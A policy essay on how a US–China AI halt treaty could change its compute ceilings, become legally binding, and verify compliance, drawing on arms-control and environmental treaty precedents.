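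Using Novichoks as weapons was illegal even during the delay, because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. The schedules mainly determine what states must declare and open to inspection. The general ban also covered the nerve agent used to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020, two months after the update. As Kelle describes, that agent combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not itself on the list.

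A list of forbidden methods would cause the same trouble in an AI agreement. The two-member draft partly avoids this by limiting runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP to techniques on a whitelist that the technical body maintains. If the technical body is slow, a new technique stays forbidden in those runs for longer. The whitelist also doesn't have to describe the most dangerous ideas; having to describe them was one of the Western governments' worries about Novichoks. But the draft's research ban does have to describe them, because researchers need to know which subjects to avoid.

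### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it. An amendment needs a majority of all parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's board, and then each state must ratify it. Scher and colleagues point out that the treaty has instead adapted through review conferences held every five years. These conferences work by consensus, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed document.

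The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted because its main terms do not go out of date. The same is true of the kiloton limit in the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspection methods did need updating, and in 1997 the IAEA's board approved a stronger model agreement. Each state decides whether to accept it, and Brazil, which enriches uranium, had not done so by 2025. If an AI agreement's FLOP ceiling were as hard to change as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would become outdated within a few years.

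### What a delay costs

Suppose the technical body finds that the $10^{24}$ FLOP ceiling has become unsafe and proposes to cut it to $10^{23}$. If training becomes three times more efficient each year and the cut takes $d$ years to come into force, a run at the new ceiling will then achieve what would have taken

$$10^{23} \times 3^{d}$$

FLOP on the day of the proposal. The table applies this to four procedures, assuming nobody objects and a Montreal adjustment takes effect the usual eight months after adoption.

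| Procedure | Time from proposal to effect | Efficiency gain | New ceiling, in FLOP at the proposal date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Director-general's emergency order** | None | 1 | $1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| **Chemical schedules** | 12 months | 3 | $3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| **Montreal adjustment** | 14 months or more | 3.6 | $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ |
| **SOLAS with the normal two years to object** | 36 months | 27 | $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ |

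Under the SOLAS timetable, the cut would arrive so late that the new ceiling would allow more capable systems than the old one did when the technical body raised the alarm. A tenfold cut would be fully offset after about 2.1 years, because $3^{2.1}$ is roughly 10. The six months' notice for a Montreal adjustment would offset a factor of 1.7 before anyone votes. If a state objected and the procedure for chemical schedules took 600 days, as it did for Novichoks, the delay would offset a factor of about 6.

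Scher and colleagues rounded the threefold rate from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, or 1.7 times after six months and 23 times after three years. The paper's range runs from a halving every five months to one every fourteen, so the three-year gain could be anywhere from 6 to nearly 150 times. Its data also end in 2023, before AI systems could do much to speed up AI research. The ban on algorithmic research should slow this progress, though nobody knows by how much.

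The old ceiling would also stay in force during the wait. Companies would know a cut was coming and could hurry to finish their largest runs first. The emergency order prevents this for only 30 days. The chemical procedure gives the director-general 60 days just to evaluate a proposal, so an emergency limit would lapse before a similar process had finished its first step. Drafters could instead keep the emergency limit in force until the ordinary procedure ends, with an overall maximum of perhaps a year.

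### Whether consensus protects the limits

Scher and colleagues claim that consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure. This is true when only one government wants a higher ceiling. For example, a new American president who wanted to raise the ceiling to help American companies would need China's consent.

The protection is much weaker if both governments want higher limits. AI companies in the two countries would probably lobby for the same changes at the same time, and the two governments could raise the limits in a day without any other party having a say.

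Better algorithms weaken a fixed ceiling, so a government that wants looser limits can also get them by vetoing every cut while claiming to defend the agreed text. At the threefold annual rate, three years without a cut would have the same effect as raising the ceiling to $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which the other government would never have accepted if proposed openly.

### Making it easier to tighten than to loosen

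A council could make limits harder to raise than to lower. Raising a limit would take consensus, while lowering one would take a simple majority or, in a council of two, the request of either member. The argument for this is that the council can later correct a limit that is too low, although companies lose money and some useful research is delayed in the meantime. If MIRI is right about the danger, there may be no chance to correct a limit that is too high.

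If Anyone Builds It proposes a fifteen-member council whose voting rules are backwards in one respect. Granting an exemption requires two-thirds of the council under *Article IV*, but changing the thresholds requires only a majority under *Article III*. Eight members could therefore raise the thresholds for everyone even if they lacked the votes to exempt one cancer model.

Governments would have good reasons to distrust a rule that made it easy to tighten limits. Existing models stay legal under both drafts, so a lower training limit helps whichever country already has the best ones. The United States could use repeated cuts to keep China behind, and China could use them against American companies that had invested more in large data centres. A state that had agreed to a ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP might be held to $10^{21}$ a few years later, with a rival able to veto any increase.

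Two safeguards would reduce this risk. The founding text could bar the easy procedure from lowering the ceiling below a set level, such as $10^{23}$ FLOP. It could also make each one-sided cut expire after a year unless the other member confirmed it. A year is long enough to gather evidence and negotiate, but thirty days probably isn't.

Another option is for the agreement itself to lower the ceiling by two-thirds every year unless both governments agree otherwise. A deadlock would then no longer loosen the limits. The schedule would sometimes be wrong, though. Over three years, permitted capability, measured in equivalent FLOP, would still grow more than fivefold at the fast end of Ho and colleagues' range and would fall to about a fifth of its original level at the slow end. The council would still need to correct the schedule, but it would start from a safer default.

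Any such rule also needs a way to decide which changes count as tightening. Replacing the FLOP ceiling with a test of what a model can do might tighten the limits for some developers and loosen them for others. The simplest answer is to treat every such mixed change as loosening and require consensus for it.

### Whether the council offers a way out

A council that can tighten limits must also be able to lift them eventually, since MIRI presents the halt as a way to gain time until researchers can build superintelligence safely. Critics who would prefer slow, supervised AI development object that the plan offers no way to end the halt. They worry that the halt would slow the safety research needed before limits could be lifted, because some of that research requires more capable models, and that the agreement might collapse before the research was finished.

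Defenders reply that the council provides a way out of the restrictions, because it can permit a system once developers make a credible case that it is safe. They add that people at that time will be better placed to judge than anyone writing a treaty now. Critics answer that a council approving new systems one by one would be running the supervised development they wanted in the first place. The two sides may therefore disagree less about the goal than about how much evidence the council should demand, and how soon.

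The drafts leave that question almost entirely open. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to reliably pursue the goals their developers intend), agreement among experts that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. But these conditions appear only in their discussion of the plan, not in the agreement itself, which has unlimited duration. The United States and China could therefore end the halt before any of the conditions are met, or continue it long after all of them are.

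In the fifteen-member draft, one party's vote could keep the formal ban in place even after every reason for it had gone. But eight council members could raise the training ceiling so far that it no longer restricted anyone. *Article XIV* requires an amendment for "fundamental revisions" to an article's purpose. A very high ceiling would surely be a fundamental revision, but the draft does not specify who decides whether a change counts as one.

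The founding text could borrow from the Montreal Protocol, whose parties base their adjustments on regular expert assessments. Before raising any limit, the council would have to publish an assessment by a panel that neither government controlled, and then wait six months. It could make emergency cuts without an assessment or a waiting period. The panel could not force the council to lift or keep the halt, but the two governments would find it harder to lift it for commercial reasons and present the decision as a scientific judgement.

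## Making the council's changes legally binding

A council can quickly vote to lower a training ceiling, but the vote achieves little unless governments have a duty to follow it and can make their companies comply. The duty comes from international law, but governments need powers under their own domestic law to enforce the new limit on companies. A state can therefore have an international obligation to apply a limit that its AI companies may lawfully ignore.

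### How a state becomes bound

The main rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. China is a party, but the United States signed and never ratified it. The United States does accept many of the rules as customary law, which binds states through their general practice.

Signing a treaty binds a state only if the treaty provides for that or the negotiating states intended it. Most important treaties also require ratification, a second formal act by which a government commits its country, normally after the legislature approves. The treaty must then enter into force, which happens when the condition its drafters set is met or, if they set none, once every negotiating state has consented.

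Until then, a state that has signed but not yet ratified must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Under an AI agreement, this would probably rule out rushing through a training run far above the ceiling. But a signatory can end this duty at any time by making clear that it does not intend to join.

The two-member draft schedules its first review conference for three years after entry into force, but it sets no condition for entering into force. By default, every state that negotiated the agreement would have to ratify it first. That rule would work well if only the United States and China negotiated the text, since the agreement would be pointless without either. If forty states took part, any of them could keep the agreement from taking effect by failing to ratify it.

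### The test ban's 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force thirty years later. It needs ratification by 44 named states, which had nuclear weapons or the potential to build them. Nine of those ratifications are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. By August 2026 the treaty had 179 ratifications, far more than many treaties that are in force have.

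A rule that every state on a named list must ratify gives each of those states a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has such a list, with 44 states on it. If each were 95% likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would do so would be $0.95^{44}$, or about 10%. In practice, some states hold back because others do. Russia revoked its ratification to match the United States, which has not ratified the treaty, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

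The test ban's aim of including the nuclear powers was sensible, because a ban without them would have achieved much less. An AI agreement could pursue the same aim with a much shorter list of required states, naming only the United States and China and requiring the other parties to account for a set share of the world's chip production. The Montreal Protocol had a similar condition, requiring at least eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for two-thirds of consumption of the chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention required 65 ratifications but named no particular states, and it entered into force in April 1997, about six months before Russia ratified.

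Delay would also harm an AI agreement more than it harmed the test ban. If ratification takes two years, a ceiling would become nine times looser in capability terms, at the threefold annual rate, before it bound anyone. Drafters could avoid this by having the figures reset on the day the agreement enters into force.

### Working before the treaty is in force

In November 1996, the states that had signed the test ban created a preparatory commission, a temporary organisation that sets up a treaty's institutions and systems before the treaty takes effect. They did this through a separate resolution, so the commission did not need the 44 ratifications that the treaty requires.

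The commission's monitoring network will have 337 facilities that detect explosions through the ground, air and sea, or detect radioactive particles and gases. The commission's head, Robert Floyd, said in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) that more than 90% of the network is ready. All 188 signatories can use the data. Russia hosts 32 of the facilities. It completed the last one in December 2023, shortly after revoking its ratification, and still sends its readings to Vienna.

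On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force. In November 2026 the commission rehearsed one in Namibia with about 250 experts, including Russians. One team acted as the inspectors and another as the inspected state. They brought about 150 tonnes of equipment, and it was the third such exercise in thirty years, according to Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026). President Trump has accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, which both deny. An inspection might help settle the matter, but nobody has the power to order one.

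The commission also has money problems. In August 2026 the European Union warned that these problems threatened the monitoring work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

Even so, states have carried out fewer than a dozen nuclear tests since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 before. A rule can evidently influence governments without being in force. But the comparison is somewhat too optimistic for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union had each learned a great deal from hundreds of tests before they stopped, so they gave up fairly little by refraining from more. A government that believes the next training run will bring a decisive advantage has much more to give up.

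A preparatory commission for AI could register chip clusters, train inspectors and try out monitoring equipment in data centres whose owners agreed. This would probably shorten the dangerous period after entry into force when the rules apply but nobody can check them. But the commission could not enforce a training ceiling or demand entry to a suspected site.

To apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, states would need to agree to provisional application, either in the treaty itself or separately. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was applied provisionally from 1948 until the WTO replaced it in 1995. Provisional obligations can have serious consequences. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos under an energy treaty that Russia had signed and applied provisionally but never ratified.

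The weakness of provisional application is that a state can easily end it. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can normally do so by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, and the convention sets no notice period. Leaving the two-member draft after it enters into force, by contrast, takes twelve months. Drafters who want the ceiling to apply provisionally should include a notice period for that phase too. Otherwise, a government could leave as soon as it was ready to start a run that the ceiling forbids.

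### Whom an amendment binds

Once a treaty is in force, the parties can amend it by agreement. Articles 39 to 41 of the Vienna Convention set the default rules for treaties with more than two parties:

- Every party must receive the proposal and may take part in deciding on it and negotiating the new text.
- An amendment binds only the parties that accept it. The others remain bound by the old text.
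- A state that joins later becomes a party to the amended treaty, but the old text governs its dealings with any party that never accepted the change.
- Some parties may change the treaty among themselves alone if this does not affect the others' rights or duties and is compatible with the treaty's purpose.

Under the last rule, the United States and China could agree on a lower ceiling for themselves without consulting anyone else. They could hardly use the rule to set a higher one, because that would undermine the agreement's purpose.

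All these rules apply only if the treaty doesn't provide otherwise, and the two-member draft apparently does. Its Article XIV makes an amendment "effective upon consensus of the Executive Council". The other parties can recommend changes but have no vote.

The wording still leaves some room for argument because it does not specify for whom the amendment becomes effective. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, expressly makes its adjustments binding on all parties. A government that disliked an amendment to the AI agreement could claim that it was effective only between the council's members and that the default rule still protected everyone else. This reading is strained, since the draft gives other parties no way to accept an amendment, but drafters could remove the doubt by adding "for all Parties".

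Neither version could bind a state outside the agreement, because a treaty creates no obligations for such a state unless it expressly accepts them in writing. The parties would therefore pursue the draft's ban on superintelligence "anywhere on earth" as a policy against outsiders, who would have no treaty duty to obey it.

### Whether a state can consent once to everything

The harder question is whether a state that joins the agreement has consented to amendments that two other governments will write years later.

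There is a reasonable case that a state consents to the council's later changes when it joins the AI agreement. States may express consent by any means they agree on, and nothing in the Vienna Convention prevents them from giving it in advance. They have often done so. Under the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, although 178 of the 193 have no seat on it at any one time. A state joining the AI agreement would know that the limits were meant to change, because Article IV provides for it, and could also withdraw. Defenders can add that requiring separate consent from every party would leave states with different ceilings.

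The precedents support a narrower power than the one in the draft. The Security Council can make decisions that bind other states, but it cannot amend the Charter. An amendment needs ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including the Security Council's five permanent members, and then binds everyone. The Montreal Protocol's parties can outvote a government on the limits for a listed chemical, but not on adding a new chemical. In both cases, states consented in advance to a defined power. Under the draft's two-member council, states would consent to whatever the United States and China later agree on, including an amendment that abolishes the right to leave.

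This last possibility weakens the argument from exit, and so do the consequences of leaving. Even under the present text, a departing state has to send its covered chip clusters to council-approved locations or make them permanently inoperable. Since the threshold for coverage is 16 H100 chips, a middle-sized country would lose nearly all the computing power that its universities and companies use for AI. It would also remain exposed to military strikes. A government might accept a bad amendment to avoid all this, and its acceptance would then be weak evidence of consent.

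A state's consent to join may also be doubtful. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state concluded it because of a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the UN Charter. The two-member draft authorises strikes on AI facilities in states outside the agreement. A country that joined after being threatened with such a strike could later argue that it was never bound. Scher and colleagues base these strikes on the right of self-defence, so they would deny that the threat was unlawful. Economic sanctions, which they also suggest for reluctant states, are harder to challenge on this ground because Article 52 mentions only force.

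Advance consent can probably cover a lower FLOP ceiling, a longer list of approved techniques or a new reporting form, because a state could foresee these changes when it joined. It is a weak basis for changes to the agreement's purpose, the exit terms or the rules on military action. The draft also has no neutral body to decide whether a change is covered. Under Article XI, disputes go to the executive council, so a state that believed the council had exceeded its powers would have to argue its case before the council. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues borrowed parts of that article, also lets parties agree to refer disputes to the International Court of Justice. Drafters could restore that option or provide for arbitration.

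### What American courts will enforce

A government cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. But a treaty obligation does not automatically give the government legal power over a private company. A leading U.S. case on this point is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whether later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties were American law.

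The case concerned methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide that farmers inject into the soil. In 1997 the parties adjusted the protocol to end its production and use in developed countries by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties would agree on later. In March 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005, of which up to 7,659 could be newly produced. They attached conditions, including that a country should permit new production only if its existing stocks were insufficient.

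The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then authorised the full 7,659 tonnes of new production, although American stocks appeared to be at least as large as the whole allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. Its expert estimated that the new production would cause more than ten deaths and 2,000 cases of nonfatal skin cancer.

The court ruled against the group. It held that the parties' decisions were "not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts could not enforce them, so the EPA had broken no American law even if it had ignored the conditions. Judge Randolph reasoned that treating the decisions as law would mean either that Congress had handed lawmaking power to an international body or that it had allowed others to amend a treaty without the President's signature or the Senate's approval. Both raised serious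 constitutional problems. The court avoided them by interpreting the decisions as political commitments, which other governments could enforce by negotiation.

He imagined that the United States ratifies a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, and that their representatives later agree on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. Nobody would think that American drivers had a new speed limit.

The ruling concerned only decisions that supplied exemption terms the protocol had left blank, not decisions that interpreted existing words. Judge Edwards stressed in a separate opinion that the court had not decided whether an international tribunal's judgments would bind the United States at home. The Supreme Court took up that question two years later in *Medellín v. Texas* and held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not automatically enforceable in American courts.

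The court also did not rule on the protocol's adjustments, which change the limits themselves. Congress had provided for these in advance in the Clean Air Act, which defines the protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties". For methyl bromide, however, Congress told the EPA to follow the phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998, and to be no stricter. If the parties had later brought the deadline forward, the EPA's instructions would not have changed.

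An AI agreement would produce both kinds of decision. A cut in the training ceiling resembles an adjustment, and Congress could provide for it in advance. An exemption for medical AI, or an addition to the list of approved techniques, is closer to a critical-use exemption. Without a suitable statute, an American developer could ignore all of these decisions. If the council lowered the ceiling to $10^{23}$ FLOP, a company could lawfully train a model with $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, even though the United States would be in breach of its obligations.

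Domestic rules also take time. The EPA proposed its methyl bromide rule five months after the parties' decision and finished it after nine. At that pace, a thirty-day emergency cut would lapse before the agency published a proposal. American agencies can skip the usual public consultation if they have good cause, and an AI statute should probably say that an emergency order from the director-general counts as good cause.

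### The Senate and the Standing Committee

To ratify a treaty, the US President needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. President Clinton signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Presidents can instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by simple majority, as Nixon did with the 1972 freeze on missile launchers.

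The Senate also insists on a role in later changes. After the Soviet Union broke up, the Clinton administration planned to recognise Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as its successors under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The administration regarded this as a matter for the President, but the Senate thought that adding parties altered the bargain. In May 1997, when the Senate approved changes to a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, it attached a condition requiring the President to submit to it any agreement that added parties to the missile treaty. Clinton accepted the condition. His government signed the succession agreement that September but never submitted it to the Senate, and it never took effect.

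Senators objected to a change in who the parties were, partly because each new party might make the treaty harder to amend. The number of missiles and radars each side could have was not in dispute. Senators would have at least as much reason to object if the council of an AI agreement gave a third state a seat and a veto. Under the two-member draft, the American representative could agree to this without the Senate, though a President might not dare to allow it.

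If a President accepted an amendment without the Senate consent that US law required, the amendment could bind the United States internationally but have no effect in American courts. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, a state can escape a commitment made in violation of its own law only if the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. China could plausibly argue that the violation was not manifest, because Presidents conclude many agreements without the Senate.

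In China, the government negotiates and signs treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones. The Standing Committee is a smaller body that exercises many of the legislature's powers between its annual sessions. A 1990 law on treaty procedure requires the Standing Committee's approval for several kinds of treaty, including political treaties and any that conflict with existing law. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many of the others.

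On 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee approved the agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The decision, published by Xinhua, is one sentence long and attaches no conditions. The approval came less than four months after China signed, while the organisation was still being set up, as Yicai reported. The procedure can be this quick for an agreement that China proposed and that places few burdens on it. A treaty that put foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres would raise harder questions, though the Standing Committee is very unlikely to reject one that the Communist Party's leadership has decided to accept.

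The 1990 law applies the same procedures to amendments. If the Standing Committee had ratified an AI agreement, a change to the main text would therefore normally need the Committee's approval too. The Committee usually meets every two months, so an amendment could wait for the next session, but this is a much smaller obstacle than getting 67 votes in the Senate.

Because of this difference, China's representative could usually deliver a promised amendment, while the American representative could promise only to seek the Senate's approval. Beijing might come to see the Senate as a second American veto. The simplest remedy is for each government to complete its domestic procedure before it votes in the council on an amendment to the main text. This would make amendments slower than Scher and colleagues intend, but speed matters far more for changes to the thresholds than for changes to the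 main text.

### Reducing the legal risk

The founding text should set out which changes the parties accept in advance. For instance, the council could be allowed to move the ceiling between $10^{23}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP and to update reporting rules and approved techniques, and these changes would bind all parties. Two-thirds of the parties, including the United States and China, would have to accept any change to the agreement's purpose, the voting rule, the exit terms or the article on military action. It is harder to decide which group definitions belong in, because a new way of building AI might force the council to redefine "training run" within weeks, but a broad new definition could also ban work that nobody had agreed to give up.

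Before ratifying, governments could pass laws requiring a domestic agency to turn the council's figures into binding rules by a fixed deadline, as long as the figures stayed within the agreed range. In the United States, the agency should probably keep the final decision. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, partly because the private body that helped to run it was subordinate to a federal agency. If the agency had a real power to refuse the council's figures, it could put the United States in breach of the agreement, but a court would be less likely to strike the law down. However the law is drafted, Congress could still override the treaty in domestic law by passing a later statute.

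Opt-outs would ease the problem of consent, and they are fairly harmless for matters such as data formats or the timing of reports. But they would defeat the agreement if they covered the ceiling on training runs. A state that cannot accept a lower ceiling could instead have a short, fixed period to change its laws, during which it would admit extra inspectors and start no training run above the new limit.

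Expiry dates give national legislatures a say after the council has acted. A new power for inspectors might lapse after two years unless a majority of the parties confirmed it, which would let the council respond quickly without making the power permanent. The same rule would be dangerous for a cut in the ceiling, because a government could undo the cut by waiting for it to expire. A lower ceiling should instead stay in force after two years unless a majority of the parties, including both council members, votes to end it.

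## Giving the council its own means of verification

A training ceiling means little if governments cannot tell whether other states respect it. Both MIRI drafts therefore provide for independent verification, meaning checks that do not rely on the inspected state's own claims.

Verification can be organized in two ways. A neutral agency can do the checking, with staff who answer to it and not to any government, as at the IAEA. Or each rival can use its own inspectors, satellites and spies, as the United States and Russia did under New START, so that it doesn't have to trust an agency or the other side. An agency's findings are more likely to persuade countries outside the dispute, while a president deciding whether to stay in the agreement is more likely to be persuaded by findings from their own government. The two-member draft tries to combine both kinds of verification.

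### How the IAEA checks a declaration

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It then declares all its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. The operator of each plant keeps accounts of what enters and leaves, and about once a year takes a physical inventory, which inspectors compare with the books. They are looking for "material unaccounted for":

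$$\text{MUF} = (B + I - O) - E$$

Here $B$ is the stock at the start of the period, $I$ is what came in, $O$ is what went out and $E$ is the stock at the end.

A plant's plutonium accounts rarely balance exactly, because nobody can measure exactly how much is stuck in the pipes. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium. At a large reprocessing plant that separates 8 tonnes a year, a measurement error of just 1% is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore supplement the accounts with seals, which can't stop anyone from opening a container but show if someone has, and with cameras pointed at the places where material could leave.

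Scher and colleagues quote the agency as saying it uses over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. Inspectors still make about 3,000 inspections and other visits a year. In the mid-2020s the agency had roughly 2,500 staff, of whom around 900 worked on safeguards and perhaps 300 were inspectors. Its regular budget was a little over €400 million a year, and somewhat more than a third of it went to safeguards.

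Until the 1990s, nuclear inspectors mostly looked at what states had declared, which left a serious gap. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites where they had been inspecting declared material. The response was the Additional Protocol, a stronger model agreement from 1997. A state that accepts it also declares uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and some research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit other places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and can wipe surfaces to check for traces of enriched uranium. Scher and colleagues count 144 states with such arrangements as of June 2025.

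The IAEA's board approves each safeguards agreement and the inspectors whom the director-general proposes, but it does not plan inspections. It receives a yearly report with the staff's conclusions about each state, and it intervenes when the staff cannot confirm that a state is complying. Each government can also refuse individual inspectors. In 2023, Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced enrichment specialists.

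An AI agency could adopt the IAEA's accounting methods fairly easily, because chips have serial numbers and, unlike nuclear material, don't get stuck in pipes. The IAEA's timetable would be much harder to adopt. The IAEA aims to detect, within about a month, the loss of plutonium that is ready for weapons use. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100 chips would take two years to reach the forbidden $10^{24}$ FLOP, so 10,000 chips running at the same rate would take about 28 hours. An inspector who visited once a month could miss the entire violation.

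Counting chips also doesn't show what they are used for. If the agency could account for 99% of the work done on those 10,000 chips, the remaining 1% would equal the output of 100 chips, enough to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about four months.

### Rivals who inspect each other

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage and repair sites. The inspectors flew to an agreed airport and only then named the base they wanted to see. The host had to stop moving missiles at that base and take the team there within about a day. At a missile base, the host declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. Covers over the warheads let the inspectors count objects without seeing the design. The two sides carried out 328 inspections, the last in early 2020.

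Even a few random checks can deter cheating. Suppose a tenth of a country's missiles carried more warheads than declared. Ten checks a year of randomly chosen missiles would have a $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, chance of finding at least one of them in the first year, and an 88% chance over two years.

Scher and colleagues note that the INF Treaty also let each side keep a permanent team of inspectors outside the gate of a former missile factory for up to thirteen years. The team could weigh any departing vehicle big enough to hold a missile, and sometimes x-ray it, but could not enter the factory. A similar team outside a data centre could measure its electricity use, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues think these measurements would provide some clues, but reasonable assurance would require equipment or people inside.

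Argentina and Brazil combined mutual inspection with a joint agency. Both had built uranium enrichment plants outside IAEA safeguards, and in 1991 their new civilian governments founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). It has a small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro and a pool of about a hundred inspectors, who otherwise work for nuclear bodies in their own countries. Each country's inspectors inspect the other's plants. The IAEA also inspects both countries under a four-way agreement and reaches its own conclusions.

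ABACC is probably the closest precedent for the two-member draft, since it puts two former rivals in charge of a joint technical body. But the IAEA could still detect violations that Brazil and Argentina agreed to overlook, whereas no outside body would monitor the United States and China. Their rivalry is also much more intense than the one between Brazil and Argentina, which was already fading when ABACC began.

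Mutual checking can also work without a treaty. Members of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, adopt common rules and review each other's compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) relays a suggestion to copy this model for AI computing. The model would suit rules such as requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, but it seems too weak for a ban that one hidden data centre could break.

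### How the two drafts mix these models

The technical body in the two-member draft does roughly what the IAEA does. It receives the registers of chip clusters and tracks every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre. A factory that it cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Declared data centres accept continuous monitoring, which may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of past work. If the technical body cannot tell whether some hardware is doing anything forbidden, the owner must switch it off, and inspectors check that it stays off.

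American and Chinese officials work alongside the technical body in every country. They approve the larger training runs on site and interview AI researchers, in some cases with the researcher's own government watching for misconduct. They also supply auditors who work permanently inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. The United States and China each run a separate national verification effort based on their intelligence services. The technical body must give both efforts everything it receives or produces, unfiltered.

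The fifteen-member draft in *If Anyone Builds It* assigns the interviews and auditing to the agency's own staff, who report to the whole council. It is stricter on one point, because it suggests monitoring researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs.

The choice of auditor matters a lot to the organisation under audit. An American AI company would have to admit an employee of the Chinese government under the two-member draft, whereas an agency could send an auditor from Norway or Kenya. The UN's experience in Iraq supports using agency auditors. Its first inspection commission there, created in 1991, relied on experts lent by governments. In early 1999 reports emerged that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, which badly damaged the commission's standing. The UN directly employed the inspectors of the successor commission.

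Agency auditors would not satisfy the United States or China, and perhaps shouldn't, since each would worry that the other had recruited people inside the agency. The simplest division of the work is to let American and Chinese auditors inspect each other's countries, as Brazilian and Argentine inspectors do under ABACC, and to send agency staff everywhere else.

### What inspectors could check in late 2026

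The table gives a rough picture.

| What the agency would check | Main methods | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **New chips** | Counting at the few factories that make processors and memory | Feasible, if China opens its factories too |
| **Sites above about 10,000 H100s** | Satellites, power use, public records | Feasible |
| **Smaller clusters** | Sales records, informants, inspections | Doubtful, and harder as clusters shrink |
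| **Training versus other uses** | Inspectors, network limits, reruns, monitoring hardware | Feasible when chips are off, early-stage when they are running |
| **Research** | Informants, interviews, automated code review | Partial; small secret efforts could escape |

New chips are the easiest to verify because few companies, mainly in Taiwan, can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think that a secret factory could not produce leading AI chips today, and that governments could still halt production if tracking failed. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, guessed that about three factories made all the main processors for AI chips. But China's own chip industry is growing, so inspectors in Taiwan would see a shrinking share of production.

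Finding chips that already exist is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could locate facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Intelligence agencies could surely do better, since Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites.

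Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Both MIRI drafts require states to declare any cluster of more than 16 H100s. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s, a tenth of the size that satellites reliably find, could perform $10^{24}$ FLOP in about twelve days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the first part of an agreement to become unworkable as the required computing power falls. They analyse only technical feasibility, and legal and political obstacles would add to the difficulty.

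The council could check a chip's location by having a trusted server send it a challenge and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip with a round-trip time of 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A cheat can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem closer only by copying its secret key onto a nearer machine. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates the method as highly effective and not invasive. The method is new to export controls, but existing technology would be enough to introduce it. It only works if chip owners cooperate, because an owner who wants to hide a chip can leave it offline.

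#### Telling training from other uses

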